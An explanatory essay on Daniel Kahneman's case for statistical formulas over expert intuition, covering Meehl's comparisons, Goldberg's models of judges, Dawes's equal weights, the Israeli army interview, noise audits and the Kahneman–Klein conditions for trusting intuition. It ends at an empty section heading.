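# Daniel Kahneman's case for formulas over intuition, and how it shaped his views on AI

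## The evidence that simple formulas predict as well as experts or better

Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024) was an Israeli-American psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics for his research on how people judge and choose under uncertainty. For most of his career he also believed that a simple rule combining a few facts usually predicts how a person or a case will turn out as well as a trained expert does, and often better. He took this view from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, and his later statements about artificial intelligence grew out of it.

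The research compares two ways of combining information to make a prediction. In clinical judgment, a person weighs the facts of a case in their head. The term comes from clinical psychology, but it also applies to a loan officer assessing a firm. Statistical prediction combines the facts by a fixed rule, so the same inputs always give the same answer. The rule may be a regression equation, which weights each fact using past cases, or just a tally of points for and against. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish the two methods by how they combine data, whatever kind of data it is, so an interviewer's impression can go into a formula once somebody has turned it into a number.

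### Meehl's comparison and the studies that followed

In 1954 Meehl published a short book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that gathered the studies in which clinical judgment and statistical formulas had both been used to predict the same outcomes. He counted between 16 and 20, depending on how strict the criteria were. Nearly all predicted whether people would succeed in training or school, return to crime, or recover from a major psychosis.

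One of the studies, by a researcher named Melton, had the usual design. Fourteen counselors forecast the first-year grades of 543 students entering an arts college. Before each forecast, the counselor interviewed the student for 45 minutes to an hour. The counselor also had the student's high school rank, an aptitude test, an English test, a checklist of personal problems and a four-page personal form. The equation used only the rank and the aptitude test, with weights taken from an earlier group of students. It was more accurate than eleven of the counselors, and the other three beat it by margins that were not statistically significant. Kahneman describes this study mostly accurately in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), though the people he calls "trained counselors" were graduate students in psychology.

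Meehl concluded that in all but one of the studies, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Grove and Meehl later rescored the exception as a tie because of an error in its statistics. Meehl was more careful in 1954 than his reputation suggests. In passages that Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl complained that the clinician in these studies "is a shadowy figure" of unknown skill and that only five of the studies scored clinicians individually. He wrote that a sweeping generalization was not yet warranted.

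In a larger test, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) collected 136 studies of health and human behavior for *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. They counted a difference only if it might matter in practice, roughly the gap between 50% and 60% accuracy. By that standard, 63 studies favored the formula, 65 showed no clear difference and 8 favored the clinician. (Grove and Meehl's preliminary count, published in 1996, was 64, 64 and 8.) On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The clinicians' training and experience made almost no difference, and clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the data the formula used and more, and in none did they have less.

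Formulas thus predict as well as experts or better, but nearly half of the results are ties. People who defend formulas usually count a tie in the formula's favor, because a formula costs less than an expert. That may be right, but it is an argument about cost, not accuracy, and it holds only where the formula actually saves the expert's time.

Kahneman puts the record more strongly than this. He writes that about 60% of roughly two hundred studies showed significantly better accuracy for the algorithms (his word for any fixed procedure for combining information), that the rest were draws, and that "No exception has been convincingly documented." The 60% matches an older tally that Grove and Meehl describe as superseded by the meta-analysis. There were also eight exceptions. Grove and Meehl searched them for a common feature, such as a profession or type of problem in which clinicians might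 excel, and found none. They attributed the eight to sampling error and to the extra information the clinicians had. This interpretation is reasonable, but both had long held a position on the question.

### Why a model of the judge beats the judge

The best evidence on why formulas predict as well as experts or better comes from *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), which reanalyzed judgments that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory to rate each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. This personality test yields 11 scale scores per person. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had picked the task because clinicians believed that it depended on the pattern across the scales, so merely adding up the scores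 ought to fail.

For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a regression equation that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores. He did not use the true diagnoses to fit it, so the equation is a model of the judge, a formula for what a given expert will say. He then checked both the ratings and the equations' predictions against the diagnoses. Predictive validity, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, was 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.31 for the typical model. For 86% of the psychologists, the model predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist did. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

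The gain is small. What makes it remarkable is that everything in the model came from the judge. An equation from the 1960s, the lens-model equation, shows where the gain arises:

validity = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Re (e for environment) is how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks the outcome. No weighted sum can do better than this.
- Rs (s for subject, meaning the judge) is how closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judge's own predictions. It drops when the judge is inconsistent, and also when the judge follows some pattern that a weighted sum cannot express.
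- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, in the outcome on one side and in the judgments on the other. It measures valid knowledge that the linear model misses.

For a judge with G = 0.9, Re = 0.6 and Rs = 0.7, and assuming C is zero, validity is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.38. If the judge's own model makes the predictions instead, Rs becomes 1, because a formula applies its weights identically every time, and validity rises to 0.54. The model has only removed the variation in how the judge applied a fairly good policy. The remaining gain, from 0.54 to 0.60, would need better weights.

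An expert can beat a formula through the C term. With the numbers above, the two square roots multiply to 0.57. The judge beats the model of the judge if C is greater than about 0.28, and beats the best linear formula if C is greater than about 0.39. Goldberg's psychologists did not come close. Their average values were G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08, so the linear part is 0.24 and the extra part is a little under 0.05. They did see something real in the profiles that a weighted sum missed, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from it.

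Two things can raise C. One is skill at reading patterns among the cues, and in Goldberg's study only this could raise it, since everyone saw the same 11 scores. The other is knowledge of a fact that the formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a particular person will go to the movies tonight. Someone who learns that the person broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula. Kahneman adds that such decisive facts are rare, and that experts who overrule a formula because they know more about the case "are wrong more often than not." There is less direct evidence for this last claim than he implies. In Melton's study, the counselors who saw the equation's forecast before making their own did slightly worse than the equation, at borderline significance. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, cite a few more experiments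 with the same result but concede that researchers had run such experiments in only a few settings.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average scored 0.35, better than the typical model, and a model of the average did no better (0.33). Averaging cancels random error much as a formula does, and it keeps whatever valid insight the judges share. It can therefore correct for inconsistency while leaving the judging to people, but all 29 have to read every file. Adding three of the test's scales and subtracting two others did better still, scoring 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best single psychologist.

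Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), call Goldberg's result the most dramatic illustration of how inconsistency affects judgment. They think the only plausible explanation is that human judgments are noisy enough to seriously reduce their validity. They also cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth that found the effect across many judgment tasks. A 1976 study by Libby seemed to show the opposite. He had 43 bank loan officers pick out which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and the officers scored 74%, while models of their judgments scored 72%. Goldberg reanalyzed the data after rescaling the skewed financial ratios and found that 72% of the models outperformed the officers they were based on.

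### Equal weights

A model of the judge might succeed because it keeps the expert's wisdom and leaves out the lapses. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who worked with Goldberg's data, realized that if so, the expert's weights should predict better than random ones. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he reports testing this with a colleague, Bernard Corrigan. For each of several prediction problems, they generated ten thousand random formulas, fixing only the direction of each cue so that, for example, higher test scores always counted in a student's favor. They also tried putting all the cues on a common scale and giving each the same weight.

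| Validity of | Psychosis or neurosis | Grades of Illinois graduate students | Later faculty ratings at Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Model of the judge | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Random weights | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Regression, tested on new cases | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Formulas with random weights predicted about as well as formulas with the experts' own weights, and a good deal better for the Oregon ratings. The experts' particular weighting of the cues added almost nothing to accuracy. They knew which cues to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and a formula that applied just this knowledge consistently predicted better than they did.

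The mathematical reason is that different weighted sums of the same cues are closely correlated. If X and Y are uncorrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, even though they weight the cues in opposite ways. The choice of weights usually matters even less when there are more cues and the cues are positively correlated with each other.

Kahneman calls this the most important development since Meehl, because it lets people write a useful formula without any data on past outcomes. But he goes too far when he says that optimal weighting "adds little or no value." In the psychiatric data, fitted weights scored 0.46 and equal weights only 0.34. Equal weights are the better choice when data are scarce. Dawes's own rule is that fitted weights need about 15 or 20 cases per cue to beat equal ones, and the psychiatric data had 861 patients and 11 scales, or about 78 patients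 per scale.

Kahneman also cites Dawes's formula for marriages, the frequency of lovemaking minus the frequency of quarrels. It predicted how happy people said they were, though Kahneman says it predicts marital stability. Among 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy ones made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more often. In later samples, the formula's correlations with rated happiness were 0.40 and 0.81.

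Experts are still needed. Dawes held that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. His best example is a study of Hodgkin's disease from a time when the illness was fatal. Pathologists rated biopsies from 193 patients on nine features, then judged the overall severity of each case. Their overall judgments had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine ratings modestly predicted survival.

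### Wine, newborns and the resistance of professionals

Chapter 21 of Kahneman's book, "Intuitions vs. Formulas", brought this literature to a general audience, largely through two examples. In one, the Princeton economist Orley Ashenfelter predicted the later prices of Bordeaux wines from the average summer temperature, the rain at harvest and the rain of the previous winter. Kahneman gives the correlation between predicted and actual prices as above 0.90, and says the formula forecasts later prices much better than the wines' early prices do. Since expert opinion helps to set those early prices, he counts this as a defeat for the experts. The defeat is less direct than in Goldberg's study, because the formula competed with market prices and not with forecasts by named tasters. The example also fits poorly among what Kahneman calls "low-validity environments", where outcomes are hard to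 predict from anything, because a correlation that high from three cues means the outcome was very predictable.

The Apgar score is a simple formula for judging whether a newborn is in distress. Before 1953, doctors and midwives judged this by eye, and different people watched for different signs. The anesthesiologist Virginia Apgar wrote down five signs (heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and color) and scored each 0, 1 or 2 one minute after birth. A total of 8 or more meant the baby was in good shape, and 4 or less meant it needed help at once. Apgar made up the formula over breakfast and gave the signs equal weight, as Dawes would have recommended. Kahneman credits the score with saving hundreds of thousands of infants, but he cites no trial comparing it with unaided judgment. Some of the benefit must have come from making everyone check all five signs, regardless of how they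 combined them.

Kahneman attributed professionals' resistance to formulas to their real skill at a different kind of prediction. Therapists constantly predict how a patient will react to a remark, and they see within seconds that many of these predictions are right. Meehl's studies tested predictions of how patients would be doing years later, on which therapists get feedback slowly or never. Therapists therefore know they are skilled without knowing the limits of their skill. Dawes had also noticed that a prediction can help make itself come true. For example, a waiter who expects a poor tip from a table may serve it carelessly and get a poor tip as a result.

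Kahneman says that people mind more when a child dies because of an algorithm's mistake than because of a human's, and that they readily turn this difference in feeling into a moral principle. Meehl thought it unethical to use a less accurate method because it felt warmer. His argument is hard to rebut if the formula does make fewer mistakes, which has to be checked for each formula and each setting.

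### The challenge from medicine

The general claim looks weakest in medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that tested diagnostic rules against doctors' judgment, with 46 comparisons across 13 conditions. In 36 of the comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of diagnoses. In two, the rule missed fewer, but only by labeling more people as ill.

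Part of the explanation is that these comparisons break Meehl's main ground rule, that both methods should work from the same data. A doctor at the bedside sees a great deal that the formula doesn't include. Dawes, Faust and Meehl knew of such cases in 1993. APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive care, had predicted less well than a specialist who had examined the patients. The three researchers suspected that the specialist had noticed valid signs that a formula could also use if someone entered them. The next version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to discharge better than doctors did. In lens model terms, the doctors had a high C because they had facts that the formula lacked.

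Doctors and formulas can also each have information that the other lacks. *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models* (2023) reports that one score, the mSOFA, predicted deaths better than the doctors did in an Iranian emergency department. The score included laboratory results that the doctors had not seen, while the doctors knew the patients' histories and had met them, so the result does not show which side combines information better. The paper also mentions that researchers had built the models on Western patients, which is another handicap for ready-made formulas.

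The medical evidence is largely consistent with Meehl's narrower thesis, that a formula is at least as good as an expert at combining the same facts. It does not support Kahneman's "no exception", at least as a statement about how formulas compare with doctors in actual practice. It also doesn't show that doctors generally beat models. Earlier comparisons, mainly in intensive care, gave mixed results, according to the Iranian paper. For a hospital deciding whether to adopt a score, the comparison in actual practice matters most, and the most likely result is that the score and the doctors predict about equally well.

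Recent work fits that expectation. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (2026) compares early warning scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs, with the judgment of triage staff. The scores did not clearly outperform the staff, and the staff may have been better at spotting patients whose outcomes could still change with treatment. The argument that a tie favors the cheaper method is weak here, because someone has to examine every patient anyway.

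## The army interview and the attempt to make people judge more like a formula

Kahneman first used Meehl's ideas in the mid-1950s, as a young lieutenant in the Israeli army's Psychology Branch. He helped to assess candidates for officer training, which taught him to distrust his own confidence. In a separate job, he redesigned the interview for combat recruits, and much of his later advice about judgment grew out of that interview.

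### The officer candidates and the illusion of validity

The officer tests came from the British Army of the Second World War. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one of them. Eight strangers, wearing numbers instead of insignia, had to get themselves and a long log over a wall about six feet high. Neither the men nor the log could touch the wall, and the log could not touch the ground. Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who lost his temper and who stopped trying after the others rejected his idea. After several such tests, they graded each candidate's leadership and decided, rarely with any doubt, who could go on to officer training.

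Every few months, Kahneman and his fellow assessor compared their grades with the opinions of commanders at the officer school. Their forecasts were "better than blind guesses, but not by much." Yet they felt just as sure when they assessed the next group. Kahneman thought his confidence worked like a visual illusion, which still looks compelling to someone who knows it is false. He named it the illusion of validity.

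Kahneman traced the assessors' confidence to how well their observations fitted together. A man who took command at the wall looked like a leader, and nothing else they saw contradicted that impression. But they had watched him only briefly, in an artificial situation where taking command could depend on who happened to be standing near the wall. They knew almost nothing about what would matter later. They still predicted that some men would be stars and others failures, when with so little information they should have kept their forecasts close to the average.

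Kahneman gives no correlation for these forecasts, and the comparison probably made them look worse than they were. The school could report only on candidates the assessors had accepted, so the feedback left out any men they had correctly rejected. This doesn't weaken his point about confidence, because the assessors believed the feedback that their forecasts were poor, yet felt almost as sure about the next candidate.

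Knowing about the illusion did not stop him from having it either. Kahneman told psychoanalysts in *Memories of a summer with David Rapaport in 1960, and possible sequelae* (2019) that after more than half a century of studying such errors, "my intuitions are pretty much just the way they were." In a 2022 interview with Frueh, *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*, he put more hope in institutions, which can change their procedures. The recruit interview was his first attempt to change such a procedure.

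### The interview for combat recruits

In 1955 the army told Kahneman to set up a new interview system. He was 21 and had a bachelor's degree in psychology, which he thought probably made him the best-trained psychologist in the army. Every draftee already took a set of psychological tests, and each man being considered for combat also had a 15- to 20-minute interview. The interviewers were young draftees themselves, mostly women, with a few weeks of training. They covered a range of topics and formed a general impression of how well the recruit would do. Follow-up studies had found these impressions almost useless.

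Kahneman had recently read Meehl's book, and he drew two lessons from it. Interviewers should spend their time on facts about the recruit's ordinary life, even though they found his mental life more interesting. And their general impression should no longer decide the result. The new interview went as follows:

1. Kahneman picked six traits that seemed relevant to combat, including responsibility, sociability and "masculine pride".
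2. For each trait he wrote factual questions about the recruit's life before the army, such as how many jobs he had held, how punctual he had been, how often he saw his friends and whether he played sports.
3. The interviewer took the traits in a fixed order and scored each from 1 to 5 before starting on the next. Kahneman wanted to limit the halo effect, in which a good first impression raises every later rating.
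4. A standard formula turned the six scores into a rating of fitness for combat, and the interviewer had no further say.

The interviewers nearly mutinied, and one complained, "You are turning us into robots!" As a compromise, Kahneman told them to conduct the interview exactly as instructed, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give him an overall score from 1 to 5.

After several hundred interviews, the army collected ratings of the soldiers from their commanding officers. The sum of the six scores predicted these ratings much better than the old general impressions had. In Kahneman's words, the interview had gone from "completely useless" to "moderately useful." He was surprised that the closed-eyes score predicted the ratings just as well as the sum did, and he settled on a final formula that gave the two equal weight. When he visited the base some 45 years later,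 the commanding officer described an interview that had changed little and still ended with the instruction to close one's eyes.

This result fits poorly with the slogan "formulas over intuition", because the closed-eyes score was a clinical judgment and it tied with the formula. Interviewers gave that score just after producing the same six ratings that went into the formula, so the way of combining the information made little difference. Most of the improvement over the old interview must have come from the earlier steps, the factual questions and the separate scoring. Kahneman introduced these together, so his results can't show which mattered more.

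Kahneman concluded that intuition adds value, provided that it comes after a disciplined collection of facts and a separate score for each trait. Equal accuracy between the closed-eyes score and the six ratings does not quite establish this. If two scores on the same scale each have validity v and correlate at r, their average has validity v × √(2 / (1 + r)). With v at 0.30 and r at 0.60, the average reaches 0.34, a worthwhile gain. With r at 0.95, it stays at about 0.30 because the second score mostly repeats the first. Kahneman does not report how closely the closed-eyes scores followed the six ratings, or how well the combined score predicted.

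In the same chapter, Kahneman advises a manager hiring a sales representative to score each candidate on six traits, add up the scores and choose the candidate with the highest total. He tells the manager to skip the closed-eyes step because the manager makes the final decision. This difference from the army procedure is defensible, since an army interviewer's hunch entered the formula with a fixed weight, while a manager's hunch could overturn the whole score.

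### Published figures on the army's interviews

The story of the 1955 interview comes mainly from Kahneman's recollection, and he gives no validity figures for either the old interview or the new one. RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* puts the old interview's correlation with performance at zero, a more exact claim than his book's description of it as "almost useless."

Other researchers did publish figures on the structured interview the army used in later decades. Dover (2002), in *The Characterization and Prediction of Soldier Performance*, describes a version that covered four dimensions and gave each draftee a score from 8 to 40. Among roughly 2,400 soldiers in non-combat jobs, the score correlated at 0.20 with their commanders' ratings of them as good soldiers, at 0.46 with the commanders' estimates of their chances in officer training, and at 0.42 with their actual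 rank at the end of service. The correlations for the army's cognitive test were slightly lower, at 0.15, 0.42 and 0.34. The interview's correlation with rank may be somewhat inflated, since the army used a composite that included the interview score to select and place people.

"Moderately useful" is a fair description of these numbers. Kahneman thought that a test with a validity of 0.20 or 0.30 was worth using and that nobody should expect much more. He had designed his interview to predict fitness for combat, but the evidence for its successor is weaker there. Dover also had ratings of 752 soldiers whose commanders had seen them fight, and all the selection scores predicted these ratings considerably less well than they predicted routine service. The cognitive test predicted the combat ratings best.

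The interviewer may not be necessary. Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar (1982), in *An Objective Group Questionnaire as a Substitute for a Personal Interview*, tested a written questionnaire that the army could give to many draftees at once. It predicted performance in basic training, as rated by commanders and fellow soldiers, about as well as the interview did. Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar recommended the questionnaire because it was cheaper. The result fits the idea that the interview was useful mainly because it asked set questions and scored the answers.

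### Bias, noise and the error equation

Goldberg's psychologists had lost accuracy through inconsistency, and late in life Kahneman made this kind of error the subject of a book. He wrote *Noise* (2021) with Olivier Sibony, a professor of strategy, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar. Bias is the average error of a set of judgments. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments that should be identical, whether they come from different people or from one person at different times. The two combine in the error equation:

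mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Each judge's error is the average error plus that judge's deviation from the average. When the errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel because the deviations add to zero.

Suppose that many appraisers value the same house, and their valuations are $3,000 too high on average, with a standard deviation of $4,000. In thousands of dollars, the bias is 3 and the noise is 4. The mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared, which is 9 + 16, or 25. Halving the noise would reduce the error to 13, while halving the bias would reduce it only to 18.25. Averaging the valuations of 100 independent appraisers divides the squared noise by 100 but leaves the bias unchanged, so the error is 9 + 0.16, or 9.16. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*,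 that the equation is "completely trivial" and yet extremely important, because it treats noise the same way as the biases he had studied all his life.

Since a formula has no noise, its whole error on a case counts as bias. If a formula valued this house $6,000 too high, its squared error would be 36, worse than the typical appraiser's. Removing noise helps only if the formula doesn't introduce a larger bias.

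Independence matters as well. *Noise* describes a school where two people rated each application and the second could see the first one's ratings. Nathan Kuncel, a psychologist advising the school, suggested hiding them. The school replied that it used to do that, but had switched because the readers disagreed so often. If the second reader follows the first, averaging their ratings removes no noise, and the school no longer learns how noisy its ratings are.

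### The insurance audit

Kahneman became interested in noise through an experiment at an insurance company. In what they called a noise audit, he and a colleague had many of the company's underwriters, the employees who set premiums, price the same cases independently. The audit does not require knowing the right price, because two different premiums for the same risk cannot both be right.

They measured noise as the difference between two people's figures divided by the average of the two. In the blogger Collins's example, prices of $200 and $400 differ by $200 and average $300, so the noise is about 66%. The company's executives expected around 10%, which was also the median answer from 828 senior executives in various industries. The median difference between underwriters was 55%, according to the passage of *Noise* that Econlib quotes, though Kahneman said "closer to 50%" in the interview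 with Frueh. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports 43% for claims adjusters, who decide how much the company pays out.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* illustrates a 55% difference with two underwriters who might quote $9,500 and $16,700 for the same policy. These errors do not cancel out, because they fall on different customers. The low quote can win unprofitable business, and the high one can drive a customer to a competitor. Similarly, if two people who each deserve five years in prison get three and seven, both sentences are wrong even though their average is correct.

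None of the executives disputed the audit or called this much noise acceptable, but they had never noticed it. One underwriter recalled discussing 75% of cases with a supervisor at first, but no longer needing to after some years. The authors think such people grow confident by agreeing with their own past decisions, without checking them against a colleague's. This resembles the illusion of validity at the officer school, except that Kahneman got regular feedback there.

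An asset management firm also found wide disagreement when it asked 42 of its experienced investors to value a stock from the same one-page description. The median difference between their valuations was 41%. Such audits show that people disagree far more than their employers think, but they cannot show how biased the judgments are or whether a formula would have set better prices.

### Delaying intuition in larger decisions

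Kahneman's main remedy was a more general form of the army interview. With Sibony and the strategy researcher Dan Lovallo, he published *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), which treats the options in a business decision like job candidates. A company considering an acquisition would first list the qualities that matter, such as the target's finances or the fit between the two firms. It would then assess each one separately on the facts, and reach an overall verdict only after finishing all the assessments. They called this the Mediating Assessments Protocol. One of its essential purposes, Kahneman said in an interview carried by the NZ Herald, "is basically to delay intuition." The final step is therefore closer to the closed-eyes score than to the strict adding-up he had recommended to hiring managers.

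The best evidence for the protocol comes from hiring. HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance* summarizes a large reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues, in which structured interviews were the strongest predictor of job performance, ahead of cognitive tests. After statistical corrections for weaknesses in the original studies, their average correlation with performance was 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variance. The correlation varied a good deal from study to study. Kahneman told Frueh that neither structured nor unstructured interviews predict success on the job very well, but that structured ones are clearly better.

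It is less certain that this advantage carries over to strategy. *Noise* applies its advice even to decisions that someone makes only once, such as President Obama's response to the Ebola outbreak of 2014. Nobody can measure noise in such a decision. But different advisers, or the same facts in a different order, might have led to a different choice, so the book concludes that "a singular decision is a recurrent decision that happens only once." This is a good argument that noise affects one-off decisions, but a weaker one that the protocol improves them. The army asked every recruit about the same six traits and could check the scores against the later performance of hundreds of soldiers. A company weighing a single acquisition has to choose its own list of qualities and will have one outcome to learn from.

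Kahneman admitted to Frueh in 2022 that the book was premature. He said an idea of this size needed at least 20 years of research before anyone published a book on it, but he had been 80 when he had the idea. He said a "fair amount" of the advice on reducing noise was speculative, supported indirectly but never tested, and he called this "sort of a confession." He also granted that uniform procedures can demoralize the people who have to follow them, as his interviewers had complained in 1955. He thought the most urgent open question about noise was whether these procedures work.

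## When expert intuition can be trusted and when a formula should replace it

Kahneman's most careful account of when to trust intuition came out of a long argument with Gary Klein, an American psychologist who had spent his career studying experts with good intuitions. They expected to disagree, but after about six years of work they subtitled their 2009 paper "A Failure to Disagree." Klein recalls in ShadowBox's *Conversations With Kahneman* that he once arrived with what he thought was a nearly final draft, and Kahneman opened the door, said "I am feeling mischievous today," and asked for major changes. Kahneman called this kind of joint investigation between opponents adversarial collaboration. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, one of his main critics for decades, suggests that Kahneman's willingness to do it may be his most important legacy, in a passage quoted in *Danny Kahneman remembered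 by Gerd Gigerenzer* (2026).

### Klein's firefighters and nurses

In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues studied how fire commanders decide what to do when they have no time to compare options. Most commanders thought of just one plan, not the two the researchers had expected, by drawing on patterns learned over more than a decade of fighting fires and talking about them. Commanders then imagined carrying out the plan. If it seemed to work, they went ahead. If it had a flaw, they tried to fix it, and moved on to the next most plausible plan only if that failed. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

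In another study, researchers interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. By asking about particular cases in detail, the researchers identified the signs the nurses were responding to. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training program.

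This evidence has to meet a lower standard than Meehl's. Researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by asking their colleagues who is best, while Meehl compared experts with a formula. Kahneman and Klein note that an experienced clinician can easily outperform a novice and still do worse than a linear model. The tasks also differ, since Meehl's clinicians chose among a few possible outcomes, while a fire commander has to come up with a plan. The nurses' task is closer to that of Meehl's clinicians, and a formula could also use the signs the nurses rely on once someone has written them down.

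### What skilled intuition requires

Kahneman and Klein adopted the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." Something in the situation reminds the expert of information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. A nurse senses that a baby is ill in much the same way that someone hears on the phone that a friend is tired.

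If intuition is recognition, the expert needs a high-validity environment, one in which stable, identifiable cues are linked to what happens next. The expert also needs enough practice to learn those cues, with quick, clear feedback. Validity in this sense is broader than Re in the lens-model equation, which covers only what a weighted sum of the listed cues can predict, because it also includes cues that no one has listed yet, such as the nurses' cues before they were listed.

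Firefighting usually meets both requirements. A burning building probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse, and a commander soon finds out whether a judgment was right. But even an experienced commander may never have seen a skyscraper fire in which the structure's heat shielding was unexpectedly damaged.

Stock picking fails because the market offers almost no cues that reliably predict prices. If public information showed that a stock would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Years of practice can't teach traders cues that don't exist, though some will get lucky and believe they have learned some.

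Long-term political forecasting looks just as hopeless. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because history depends on unforeseeable accidents. They ask the reader to imagine the 20th century if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. Still, it is risky to infer from experts' failure that an environment is unpredictable, since they may be missing something. Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments covered shorter periods. Kahneman said in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018) that for questions up to about six months ahead, careful amateurs had beaten CIA analysts, and the top 2% in one year did about as well the next. So the validity of political forecasting depends on how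 far ahead the forecast is.

Poker, by contrast, is a high-validity environment even though luck decides many hands. A skilled player learns to recognize good bets, which make money over time although some of them lose.

An early 20th-century physician often had a hunch that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment like this "wicked" because people learn the wrong lesson from the feedback. The physician's feedback was fairly quick and perfectly clear, but like Dawes's waiter, he also needed outcomes that his predictions did not affect.

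### Why confidence is no guide

A skilled intuition and a bad guess feel the same to the person who has them. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard get this wrong, as do about 90% at some less selective ones, although checking the answer takes only a few seconds. Weak, redundant evidence can also make people very confident, much as a coherent impression did for the assessors of officer candidates. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise ignoring how confident an expert is and asking whether the environment is regular and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities.

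An expert's intuition can be reliable for one task and unreliable for another in the same job. A 1992 review by James Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and astronomers, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and bad at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Klein, who found that engineers and weather forecasters usually decline questions outside their field, was more interested in experts who notice that a case is unlike any they have seen, whereas Kahneman was more interested in people who don't notice, such as a financial analyst who understands a company's business well and so assumes they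 can tell whether its shares are cheap.

Fractionation makes the framework more realistic but also harder to use. Kahneman and Klein describe medicine as an environment of fairly high validity. Yet they list diagnosing throat infections and gastrointestinal disorders among the tasks where formulas beat people by the widest margins in the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues. Those tasks may have weak cues or poor feedback. But Kahneman and Klein give no way to measure a task's validity in advance, so it is too easy to decide after an expert fails that the environment must have been irregular.

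### When to use a formula

Kahneman and Klein did not think that Meehl's studies showed people to be stupid. Given enough practice and quick feedback, people usually find cues that are simple and strong. In their view, formulas clearly outperform people under two quite different conditions:

- Validity is very low. Statistical analysis can find weak cues that people miss, and a formula then applies them consistently. The formula is still often wrong, but less often than a person.
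- Validity is very high. People could do the task almost perfectly, but their attention sometimes lapses. The example in the paper is the automatic transport systems in airports.

Their example of low validity is personal lending, where few borrowers default and it is hard to tell which ones will. They write that replacing loan officers with formulas has made decisions faster, cheaper and less influenced by race and gender, but they cite no study for this.

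Building a formula has its own requirements. Kahneman and Klein list five:

1. confidence that the list of variables is adequate;
2. a reliable outcome that someone can measure;
3. a body of similar cases;
4. benefits large enough to justify the cost;
5. a low chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete.

The army interview could meet these requirements, but a one-off acquisition fails the third.

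They also agreed that people must supervise a formula that replaces human judgment, and keep checking how well it performs and whether the environment has changed. But people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, which psychologists call automation bias. This is probably worst in the high-validity case, where the formula was brought in because people's attention lapses. A supervisor has even less to stay alert for when the system almost never fails. This kind of supervision doesn't require anyone to approve each decision, and Kahneman was later very skeptical of letting people overrule a formula case by case.

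### Where Kahneman and Klein still disagreed

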